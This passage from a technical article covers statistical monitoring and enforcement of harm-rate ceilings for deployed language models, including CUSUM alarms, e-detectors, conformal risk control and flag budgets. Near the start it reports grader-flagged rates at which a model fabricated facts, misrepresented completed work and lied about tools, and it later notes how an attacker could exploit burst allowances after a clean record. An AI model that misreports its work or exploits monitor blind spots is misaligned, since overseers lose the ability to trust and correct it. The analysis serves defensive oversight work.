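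| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Users or messages with possible signs of distress or dependence | Replies that a grader marks for one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour |
| Denominator | Users active in a given week, or all messages | Sampled assistant turns |
| Time window | A week, dates not given | Days 7 to 21 after release |
| Labels | OpenAI's detection system, based on definitions that clinicians reviewed | GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each category |
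| Stated uncertainty | Estimates "may change materially"; no intervals | One standard error, for sampling only |

Besides the figures for psychosis and emotional attachment, OpenAI estimates in the October report that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Without the detector's sensitivity and specificity, readers can't correct the figures for missed cases and false positives.

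For the model's replies, OpenAI reports relative changes in production traffic, such as an estimated 65% fall in undesired responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model also gave undesired responses in 8% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health, but OpenAI chose these conversations to be difficult. It warns in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that error rates on such tests "are not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying the 8% by the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania gives about 8 bad replies per million messages, but this is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate in production.

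Williams and colleagues do measure replies, and for GPT-5.4 they report 322.3 flags per 100,000 turns for fabricated facts, 259.1 for misrepresenting completed work and 206.8 for lying about tools. They also report the lower rates for disallowed content. They describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

For the rarest categories, grader errors could easily exceed the sampling error. The study's GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 items, so the rate of 3.7 self-harm flags per 100,000 turns corresponds to about 26 flags and has a standard error of about 0.7 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 in 100,000 harmless replies, more than half of those 26 flags would be false. Reviewers could check this by reading the 26 flagged replies, but they would have to read hundreds of thousands of unflagged ones to find out how many harmful replies the grader missed.

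OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates typically differed from the later production rates by a factor of 1.5. This agreement does not show that the graders measured the rate of harmful outputs accurately, because both rates came from the same graders. If the graders doubled every rate, the forecasts would match production just as closely.

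Neither set of figures supports a claim about a long-run rate of harm. The October report covers a single unspecified week and counts signs in users. The GPT-5.4 rates support an estimate of how often the graders flagged one part of ChatGPT's traffic over two weeks. That part includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes temporary chats, business accounts, the programming interface, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The sample puts no bound on the harm rate in the excluded traffic, and even in the sampled traffic the rates often varied from week to week.

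Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the flag rates were within about a factor of three of the production rates on average. For the six categories most closely related to agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside auditor could have humans check the WildChat replies. Measuring the graders' errors on production traffic would require random samples of flagged and unflagged replies, which only OpenAI can provide.

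## Detecting a change in the rate

Because traffic and models change, an operator needs an alarm that sounds soon after harmful outputs become more common. The running rate is a poor alarm. When the flag rate jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 after 10 million interactions, as in the earlier example, the running rate takes another million interactions to reach a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. If an update causes the jump, and every harmful output is flagged and no harmless one is, the updated model produces 10,000 harmful outputs in that time.

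With these rates, the delay is always a tenth of the length of the earlier log, so after 100 million interactions it would be 10 million interactions. Each new interaction has less weight in the running rate than the one before, which makes the rate converge but also makes it slow to reflect a change.

### The CUSUM statistic

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with such alarms. Its classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A CUSUM monitor scores how much better recent flags fit a raised rate p₁ than the ordinary rate p₀. With p₀ = 1 in 10,000 and p₁ = 1 in 100, it works as follows.

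1. Start the score at 0.
2. After a flagged interaction, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 4.61.
3. After an unflagged interaction, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which lowers the score by about 0.01.
4. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Sound the alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

Because of step 4, the model's good record over the 10 million earlier interactions doesn't offset evidence of a later change. The score is the log-likelihood ratio for the recent stretch with the strongest such evidence. With b = 16.1, a typical run after the update might go like this.

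| Interactions since the update | Score before the flag | Score after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 180 | 3.42 | 8.03 |
| 250 | 7.34 | 11.94 |
| 390 | 10.56 | 15.17 |
| 460 | 14.48 | 19.09 (alarm) |

### False alarms and delay

Two numbers describe such an alarm. The *average run length* is the average number of interactions before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the average number of interactions between a change and the alarm. Raising b increases both.

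A threshold of b = ln A guarantees an average run length of at least A. After the change, the score rises on average by

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

per interaction, so the delay is roughly ln(A)/D. D measures how much information one interaction carries about which rate is the true one. In the example it is 0.0362. For a run length of 10 million, ln A is 16.1, which gives a delay of about 450 interactions, or four or five harmful outputs instead of 10,000. The true average is nearer 470, because the last flag usually carries the score past the threshold. In Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, a rigorous version of the formula adds a term for chance variation and bounds the delay at about 610.

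Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of A. On a stream of 18 billion messages a week, a run length of 10 million could mean 1,800 false alarms a week. Cutting these to one a year would raise the delay only to about 760 interactions.

But an alarm with a finite run length will eventually sound falsely on an endless stream. An operator can instead limit the probability of ever having a false alarm, as a confidence sequence limits the probability of ever being wrong. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, show how to do this by giving later possible starting times smaller shares of the permitted error. The detection delay then grows with the age of the stream. With a 5% limit, the formula gives a delay of about 990 interactions for a change after 10 million interactions and about 1,370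 for one after 10 billion.

### What CUSUM must know in advance

CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay for its average run length, but only if the operator knows both p₀ and p₁. If p₁ is wrong, the alarm can be very slow. The table compares two CUSUM alarms, each with a guaranteed run length of 10 million, on the example stream.

| New rate | Running rate reaches the ceiling after | CUSUM with p₁ = 1 in 100 | CUSUM with p₁ = 1 in 1,000 |
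|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 470 | 800 |
| 1 in 500 | 9 million | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | never | 2.5 million | 50,000 |

An error in p₀, the assumed ordinary rate, changes how often false alarms occur. The CUSUM with p₁ = 1 in 100 runs for an average of about 3 billion interactions before a false alarm when p₀ is correct, far above the guaranteed minimum. If the ordinary rate is really 3 in 10,000, that average drops to about 25 million.

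Shin and colleagues relax these requirements with *e-detectors*, which extend the betting method for confidence sequences. An e-detector works like a gambler who receives one unit of money before every interaction and bets part of the total held so far that the interaction will be flagged, at odds that are fair if the rate is p₀. While the rate is p₀, no strategy makes money on average, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds the number of units received. If the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 10 million, the gambler must on average have received at least 10 million units by then. This argument is a complete proof of the guarantee on the run length.

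This version, which adds up the money from all starting times, is the Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector. CUSUM tracks only the unit that has grown the most, so at the same threshold it never raises an alarm before the e-detector does. In the example, the gambler's wealth stays around 100 during a stretch without flags, and each flag multiplies it by about 100, so three flags close together are enough to raise an alarm.

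The odds only have to be fair or worse for the gambler, so the flag probability can vary and depend on the past, as long as it never exceeds p₀. An operator can therefore set p₀ to the ceiling and ignore changes below it. For a jump to 1 in 100, this choice raises the detection delay from 450 to about 1,150 interactions.

The monitor also doesn't need to know the new rate, because the gambler can divide the money among several bet sizes. If the money is divided equally among ten sizes, detection takes at most about 64 more interactions than if the best of the ten were known in advance. Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for a standard model. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

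### Harmful and harmless shifts

Much of a deployed system's traffic can change without making its outputs worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore argue for an alarm that responds only to a rise in risk, meaning the average of a chosen loss (the error rate, for example). Later monitors for deployed models build on their test or are compared with it.

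Before deployment, the operator uses a labelled sample to compute an upper bound on the model's normal risk. During deployment, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the current risk. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. For a stream of flags, the operator can replace the normal risk with a fixed ceiling.

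Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on a network trained to read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the image corruptions they applied, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although people would hardly notice the shift. On colour photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

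Their method monitors a population rate, but when the distribution keeps drifting, it tests the *running risk*, the average since deployment began. In the example of the updated model, it would need more than the million interactions that the running rate takes, because its lower bound lies below the running rate. They note a remedy from Gary Lorden's 1971 work: start a new test at every observation and sound the alarm when any of them rejects. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of 1/δ, which is only 20 observations for δ = 5%, so δ has to be far smaller than in a certificate.

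The method also needs true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by applying prediction-powered inference in each round of monitoring. Its limit on false alarms holds however bad the machine labels are. One of its three test applications uses a language model as the judge. It also monitors the running risk of a population, so a long good record still delays detection.

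### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal martingales instead. The monitor scores how unusual each new observation is and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A hypothetical gambler bets that the ranks are uneven, and growth in the gambler's wealth is evidence of a change.

An ordinary conformal martingale also raises an alarm for harmless changes, such as an influx of younger patients whose illnesses are easy to predict. WATCH has a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts reweighting the old data to resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm if its wealth still grows. The pair also suggests a cause. If both martingales react, the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the main one reacts, the relation between inputs and correct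 answers has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after the first 500 of 3,000 observations in data from a survey of medical spending. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. They also measured how many observations each method needed to detect harmful changes.

| Data | WATCH, chance of any false alarm at most 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same run length |
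|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times faster under the strict limit on false alarms, but much of that advantage disappears when both methods only have to control the run length. None of these experiments involved a language model. WATCH monitors a population, but it detects changes in the distribution of the data, not a rate above a ceiling, so it could raise an alarm because harmful outputs had become rarer.

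### Monitors for language models

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors the scores that a safety classifier gives to a stream of prompts. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. In 800 runs covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift, it detected 86.8% of shifts without also raising an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. With the 100-score window, the average detection delay was about 40 prompts.

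These changes were easy to detect because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign. Leong set the alarm thresholds by simulation, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for an unending stream. On more varied production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor. The monitor tracks a population of scores, which can shift without more of the model's outputs being harmful.

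Monitoring raw text is also difficult because nobody knows in advance which feature of the text will change. A narrow measure quickly detects the change it was built for but misses others, while a broad one is slow to detect any change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) has the gambler choose a new feature to bet on before each observation, using everything observed so far. A language model can propose these features in words.

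The fair odds depend on how common the feature was before the change, which Zhou and colleagues estimate from a calibration set. They prove that the run-length guarantee holds in the limit as this set grows, and 30 examples were enough in their experiments. On three real datasets, including one from software that drafts clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. This is again population monitoring. Thirty examples would provide very little information about a feature that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, so the result does not directly apply to rare harms.

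None of these methods separates a change in the model from a change in its users. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) separates them by sending the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and betting on differences between their behaviour scores, for example for toxicity. A change in traffic affects both versions, so it produces no false alarm. The test needs continued access to the old version.

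Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, try to detect when a single output or conversation is going wrong. A second model scores the text as it is produced, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of safe conversations triggers an alarm. On mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model, this rule caught wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than more complex sequential tests, but those tests caught more wrong answers. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, the rule caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. With a scoring model trained for the task, it caught nearly all of the harmful outputs in another dataset.

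A threshold suited to interrupting individual conversations is a poor choice for monitoring the rate. If an operator treated each of these alarms as a flag and ran CUSUM on the flags, the false alarms would obscure rare harms. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of safe conversations and 80% of harmful ones. When the share of harmful conversations rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the flag rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.75%. With the same run length of 10 million, CUSUM then needs about 29,000 conversations to detect the rise, instead of 450.

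### Changes that an alarm misses

A statistic that gives a fast alarm doesn't converge to the long-run rate. One such statistic is the share of flags among the latest 10,000 interactions. If the alarm is set at ten flags, it sounds within about 900 interactions of the update in the example. But while the rate stays at 1 in 10,000, the window contains no flags 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time, and this variation doesn't shrink as more interactions are observed. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but a slower alarm, and Shin and colleagues note that the best length depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know. A CUSUM score doesn't estimate the rate, but the operator can run it alongside an estimate, since it adds only one more number to store.

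An alarm set for large jumps can also stay silent while the long-run rate is above the ceiling. Suppose three harmful outputs in a row occur every 2,500 interactions, with no others. The rate is 0.12%, above the ceiling of 0.1%. The CUSUM score for a jump to 1 in 100 rises to about 13.8 with each burst, below the threshold of 16.1, and returns to 0 long before the next one, so the alarm never sounds. The running rate, which was slow in the earlier example, does settle above the ceiling here.

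Slow drift is easy to miss when the operator keeps updating the baseline. If the rate rises by 5% from each million interactions to the next, the first two counts will be about 100 and 105, a difference well within chance variation. After 48 steps the rate has grown tenfold. A monitor that compares each million only with the previous one will probably miss this rise, but a CUSUM with a fixed p₀ and a p₁ of 1 in 1,000 will detect it. However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated as harmless changes accumulate. Xie cites work on multi-agent AI systems, where learning and drift can make a fixed baseline inadequate.

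Adding up different kinds of harm can hide a change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studies a model's tendencies to refuse dangerous requests or accept shutdown, and reports a change that a single overall score would have missed because it affected only some of these tendencies. When its tests find no change, the method also bounds how large a change could still be present. Operators of a CUSUM alarm need a similar figure, because with p₁ set to 1 in 100, the alarm has about a two in three chance of not going off in the million interactions after a fivefold rise from 1 in 10,000.

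### What an alarm does to an earlier certificate

An alarm is evidence that the flag probability has changed, so the operator can no longer apply an earlier certificate to future outputs. Only the bound on the average risk during the logged interactions is still valid.

Shekhar and Ramdas's detector starts a new confidence sequence at every interaction and raises an alarm when no single rate lies in all the current intervals. If the rate is constant, this can happen only when at least one interval is wrong. If each confidence sequence has error probability α, the average number of interactions before a false alarm is at least 1/α. Guaranteeing an average of 10 million therefore requires an error probability of at most one in 10 million, whereas 95% confidence sequences guarantee an average of only 20.

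A monitor that permanently excludes rates reaches the same contradiction when it has excluded every candidate. Howard and colleagues warn that its interval may be extremely narrow just before this happens, and that after the restart the monitor has almost no information about the rate. The monitor can therefore issue its narrowest certificate just before the alarm, when that certificate is already out of date.

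The operator can't simply estimate the new rate from the flags that caused the alarm. In a false alarm, four flags might fall within 235 interactions and suggest a rate of 1.7%, although the true rate is still 0.01%. The alarm sounded because those interactions happened to contain unusually many flags. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) explains that ordinary confidence intervals fail here because the data determine when observation stops, and uses confidence sequences instead.

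The simplest way to rebuild the certificate is to start a new log after the alarm and any repair. Certifying a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence then takes at least another 2,995 clean interactions, however long the old log was. Twenty restarts at 95% confidence could produce one wrong certificate on average, so an operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong certificate over the life of the service has to divide that 5% among all the restarts.

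## Enforcing a long-run rate instead of certifying it

Certificates and alarms don't change the model's outputs. An operator who can withhold outputs can also enforce the ceiling θ, by counting flags and withholding an output whenever one more flag would push the rate above θ. This keeps the long-run rate at or below θ without any assumptions about future traffic.

### A budget of flags

The operator first replaces the limit with a budget. If F_n is the number of flagged outputs that the system has released in the first n interactions, then after every n

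F_n ≤ θn + c,

where c is a fixed starting allowance. A refusal counts as an interaction without a flag. With θ = 1 in 1,000 and c = 10, the system may release at most 1,010 flagged outputs in its first million interactions.

The budget is a safety property, since one moment with too many flags breaks it permanently. It also keeps the upper limit of the running rate at or below θ, because dividing F_n ≤ θn + c by n gives r_n ≤ θ + c/n, and c/n tends to 0. The budget is stricter than this long-run ceiling. If every output independently has probability exactly θ of a flag, the long-run rate is θ, but chance fluctuations eventually push F_n above θn + c, however large c is. A monitor can check the budget with two counters, but no yes/no monitor can track the long-run ceiling.

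A gate enforces the budget by refusing any output whose flag would take F_n above θn + c. A refusal leaves the number of flags unchanged while the allowance grows by θ, and the gate releases a flagged output only if the new count stays within the allowance. So if the budget held after the previous interaction, it holds after this one. This holds for any sequence of prompts and outputs, including one that an adversary chooses.

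A gate that receives each flag before release could refuse every flagged output. The budget is useful when that would mean refusing too many outputs, as with the classifier in the earlier example, 92% of whose flags were false. It is also useful when the flag arrives only after release, for example from a reviewer. The gate must then treat each output as one that might be flagged, and release it only if the budget has room for one more flag.

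The table follows both kinds of gate for ten interactions, with θ = 0.2 and c = 1.

| Interaction | Output deserves a flag | Flags allowed so far | Gate that sees the flag first | Gate that sees it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.2 | releases (flag 1) | releases (flag 1) |
| 2 | yes | 1.4 | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | no | 1.6 | releases | refuses |
| 4 | yes | 1.8 | refuses | refuses |
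| 5 | yes | 2.0 | releases (flag 2) | releases (flag 2) |
| 6 | no | 2.2 | releases | refuses |
| 7 | yes | 2.4 | refuses | refuses |
| 8 | no | 2.6 | releases | refuses |
| 9 | no | 2.8 | releases | refuses |
| 10 | yes | 3.0 | releases (flag 3) | releases (flag 3) |

Both gates release three flagged outputs in ten interactions, exactly what the budget allows. But the first gate releases seven outputs in total and the second releases only three, so the flagged share of released outputs is 43% for the first and 100% for the second.

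An operator who cares about that rate can make the allowance grow only with released outputs. The second gate then refuses everything after its first flag. Another release would need room for two flags, but the allowance for two released outputs is only 1.4, and refusals no longer add to it. A larger c makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A gate rarely has to act on a model that is well below the ceiling. If flags are rare and independent and occur at half the permitted rate, the first gate with c = 10 has at most about a 4 in a million chance of ever refusing anything.

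### Adaptive conformal inference

The budget gate releases everything until the allowance runs out, then stops. A more gradual method tightens the criterion for release a little after each error. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for forecasts that consist of a set of values, such as a range for tomorrow's share-price volatility. The true value should fall outside the set at a chosen rate θ, such as 10% of the time.

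Each possible value has a score for how badly it fits the forecast, and the set contains the values that score below a certain quantile of past scores. Ordinary conformal inference always uses the 1 − θ quantile, which gives the right error rate if the data are exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès use the 1 − a_t quantile instead and adjust the level a_t after each step:

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(θ − err_t).

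Here err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the level by 0.0005, so nine correct sets reverse the effect of one error on the level.

The average error approaches θ on every possible sequence. The proof is short.

1. The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it drops below 0, the next set contains every value, so an error is impossible and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the next set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level can't overshoot either end by more than γ.
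2. Adding up the updates from step 1 to step T cancels all the intermediate levels. If E_T is the number of errors so far, this leaves a_{T+1} − a_1 = γ(θT − E_T).
3. Rearranging gives E_T/T − θ = (a_1 − a_{T+1})/(γT).
4. By the first step, the difference between a_1 and a_{T+1} is at most max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ, so

|E_T/T − θ| ≤ (max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at θ = 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the average error is within 1.8 percentage points of its target after 10,000 steps and within 0.018 points after a million. The bound doesn't rely on probabilistic assumptions, so it holds even when the data are dependent or drift over time.

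To use the rule as a gate, let err_t be 1 if the system releases an output that later receives a flag, and let the gate refuse everything when the level is below 0. The level then still can't fall below −γ, and the third step gives

E_T ≤ θT + 1 + a_1/γ.

This is the budget property again, with c = 1 + a_1/γ. For a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, with a_1 = θ and γ = 0.005, c is only 1.2. The original lower bound, which keeps the error rate from falling too far below θ, doesn't carry over because releasing everything doesn't guarantee an error. An operator wouldn't want that lower bound anyway, since it would require a harmless model to produce flags.

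Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive sets performed well on all of them. They displayed results for four stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method's error rate over two-year windows varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently with probability 10%. The four included the mortgage company Fannie Mae, through the 2008 financial crisis.

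### Risk control for language models

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended the conformal approach from coverage to other bounded losses, such as the share of wrong claims in an answer. In the standard version, a developer chooses a threshold once, using labelled examples. For example, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) sets a threshold on the scores of individual claims in a model's answers, using examples that annotators have checked for factual accuracy. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and later traffic are exchangeable, so it can fail if the traffic changes.

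Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, measured this by having GPT-2 continue 4,000 prompts and a classifier score the toxicity. They arranged the prompts in blocks of different toxicity and aimed for the score to exceed a threshold 10% of the time. When the threshold was fixed at the start, the score exceeded it 13.3% of the time overall and 14.4% of the time just after each change of block. Every method that kept updating the threshold reached the 10% target. Giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one hardly helped, and they prove that the long-run bound is the same for any weighting.

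The updates need a label after every step, but users usually react only to the answers they see. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives a method that learns from a thumbs up or down on each answer. The system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold drawn at random from 1,000 candidates, and otherwise abstains. Every candidate at or below the model's confidence would have released the same answer, so one rating updates all of them. Lee, Jung and Park prove that the amount by which the error rate among answered questions exceeds its target shrinks roughly like 1/√T over T questions, as long as the system keeps answering a reasonable share of them. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4 and a 10% target, the error rate among answers fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% when the model answered everything.

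### When a target forces refusals

If a model is wrong much more often than the target allows, the system has to refuse many inputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Suppose the model's error rate is μ when it answers everything, and the system releases a share p of its outputs. At most a share θ of the released outputs may be wrong, and at worst all the refused ones are, so μ ≤ θp + (1 − p). The share of refusals is therefore at least

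(μ − θ) / (1 − θ).

No gate can do better, however large its calibration set. Kotte reports these minimums for a target of 10%, with error rates averaged over five open-weight models.

| Task | Error rate when answering everything | Minimum share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Questions typed into Google (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
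| Humanities exam questions (MMLU) | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Filling in structured records (JSON) | 3.3% | 0% |

A gate reaches the minimum only if its score perfectly separates wrong outputs from correct ones. If the score carries no information and μ is above θ, the only valid gate refuses everything. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Between 51 and 80 of these were certified, depending on the statistical bound, and none of the certified ones exceeded its target on the test data. The 51 that all three bounds certified refused 6% to 8% of test inputs on average. At a target of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for finding names, but only 13% of those for answering questions.

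Harmful outputs are usually much rarer than these errors, so the minimum is small and the quality of the score matters more. In the earlier example, where 100 outputs per million are harmful, refusing everything the classifier flags means refusing about 1,090 outputs per million and leaves about 10 harmful ones. A perfect score would reach the same rate with only 90 refusals per million.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in 16 combinations of model and datasets. The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, above the 10% target. The fixed thresholds let the error rate exceed the target in 14 cases and released almost nothing in the other two. Kotte reports that adaptive conformal inference also failed in 14 cases, but the paper's update lowers the required confidence after an error, so it releases more outputs when it should release fewer.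 The result is therefore weak evidence about Gibbs and Candès's method.

Kotte's own monitor for such shifts keeps a confidence sequence for the error rate at each candidate threshold and releases outputs only at thresholds where the upper bound on that rate is below the target. Its error rate never exceeded the target in the 16 cases, and it released 65% to 97% of outputs on streams where the target was achievable. It requires labels for both refused and released outputs.

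The paper also proves that a gate with labels only for released outputs can't guarantee that the running error rate of those outputs stays below the target at every moment. If an adversary makes the first released output wrong, the rate is immediately 100%. Kotte blames the missing labels, but the proof relies only on the gate deciding before the label is available. It therefore also applies to Kotte's monitor, whose bound is on the average risk of past outputs at a threshold. A budget with c of at least 1 avoids the problem because it allows that first error.

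### Late, missing and wrong labels

If each label arrives d interactions late, a gate that waits for labels can let through up to d flagged outputs beyond its limit before it reacts. This doesn't change the long-run rate, because d/n tends to 0, but d can be large. It is a million for a service that handles a million interactions a day and takes a day to review each one.

The gate can prevent this by counting every output as flagged until its label arrives, but it then refuses far more outputs. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and c = 10, it could release only 1,010 of the first day's million outputs. If reviewers label only a random 1% of outputs, each flag they find must count as 100, and the guarantee becomes statistical.

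Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the guarantee is about flags, and a harmful output that the classifier misses doesn't count against the budget. In the worked example, if the classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the harmful outputs it misses would rise from 10 to 50 per million, while the gate's count of flags would fall. Lee, Jung and Park used a small model to label answers in their main experiments, and it agreed with human annotators 91.69% of the time. The disagreement, about 8%, is nearly as large as their 10% target for errors.

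### Averaging away a burst of harm

Even with perfect labels, a long-run limit can allow a burst of serious harm after many harmless outputs. After a million interactions without a flag, a gate enforcing a limit of 1 in 1,000 would let an attacker obtain 1,000 harmful outputs in a row. Adaptive conformal inference allows bursts in the same way. With a target error rate θ = 0.001 and step size γ = 0.005, about 200,000 clean interactions raise the level from θ to 1, and about 200 consecutive errors then bring it down to 0. Opoku and Banahene show that over any K steps, the error rate exceeds θ by exactly the fall in the level divided by Kγ. For example, with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02, an error rate of 20% over 120 steps corresponds to a fall of 0.24.

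Khosravi and Huo (2026) make this objection in *Conformal Selective Acting*, using the example of a hospital's medical assistant. The contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check for problems such as wrong dosages. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers breaks the contract even if the average later recovers, because "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred".

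Their method keeps a betting account for each of 15 candidate thresholds and uses the most permissive one with enough evidence of safety. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays close to the target at all times simultaneously. The proof assumes that failures become more common as the threshold loosens and that the system changes only slowly within each monitoring period. In their experiments, it was the only one of ten methods that always met the target without refusing everything. But their theorem also allows an early burst of failures, because it adds a margin to the 5% target that shrinks as more answers are released. If the unspecified constant in the theorem's main term is 1 and δ is 5%, the margin after 1,000 answers is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the target.

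A more direct remedy is to cap the unused allowance that the gate can accumulate. If the cap is c, any K consecutive interactions contain at most θK + c flags. With c = 10 and a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, an attacker could get at most 10 flagged outputs in a row, even after a year without any. For adaptive conformal inference, capping the level at 0.05 has a similar effect, and the upper bound on total errors still holds. The drawback is that the gate has to refuse more during a bad week, even when the rate for the whole year is well below the ceiling.

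### Bounded windows and fairness shields

Runtime enforcement tools can impose such limits over a fixed period. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, called a shield, that watches another system's decisions, such as which loan applicants to accept, and changes some of them. It guarantees that the difference between two groups' acceptance rates is below a limit after T decisions, on every run. Changing a decision carries a penalty, and the method minimizes the expected total by computing the shield backwards from the end. A finished sequence adds no further penalty if it is fair and an infinite one if it isn't. At each earlier point, the shield compares the expected penalty of keeping the decision with that of changing it. The calculation stays manageable because it depends only on the counts of applicants and acceptances in each group.

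The shield needs an estimate of how future applicants will be distributed. In their later work on monitoring fairness, Henzinger and colleagues describe this as a limitation, but according to the shields paper, a wrong estimate makes the shield less efficient without affecting its guarantee. In the experiments, decisions made without a shield broke the fairness limit in 44% of cases for equal acceptance rates and in 65% for equal acceptance rates among qualified applicants, while decisions made with a shield never broke it. The loss of accuracy was below 9% for the first criterion but reached about 60% on one dataset for the second.

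Repeating the shield in every period does not always make the whole stream fair. Suppose the first ten applicants include one from group A and nine from group B, and all are rejected. The next ten include nine from A and one from B, and all are accepted. Each period treats the groups equally, but overall 90% of applicants from A are accepted and only 10% from B.

A ceiling on a single rate avoids this problem. Cano and colleagues prove that if a rate stays within fixed bounds in every period, it stays within the same bounds overall, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each period. An operator who limits flags to 10 in every 10,000 interactions therefore also keeps the long-run rate at or below 1 in 1,000. But if the count restarts at fixed times, 20 flags can still occur close together, with 10 at the end of one period and 10 at the start of the next.

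### Separate budgets and severity weights

A single budget can also hide a high rate in one part of the traffic. Lee, Jung and Park mixed easier and harder questions in one stream and set a single target of 10%. The error rate among answers was 5% to 7% on the easier questions and 16% to 21% on the harder ones.

Giving each group of users or kind of harm its own budget prevents this. If each of G groups has the same ceiling θ and its own allowance c, there are at most θn + Gc flags in total, so the overall long-run ceiling still holds. The guarantee is weak for small groups. With θ = 1 in 1,000 and c = 10, a group with only 1,000 interactions can have up to 11 flagged outputs, a rate of 1.1%. The groups also have to be known in advance.

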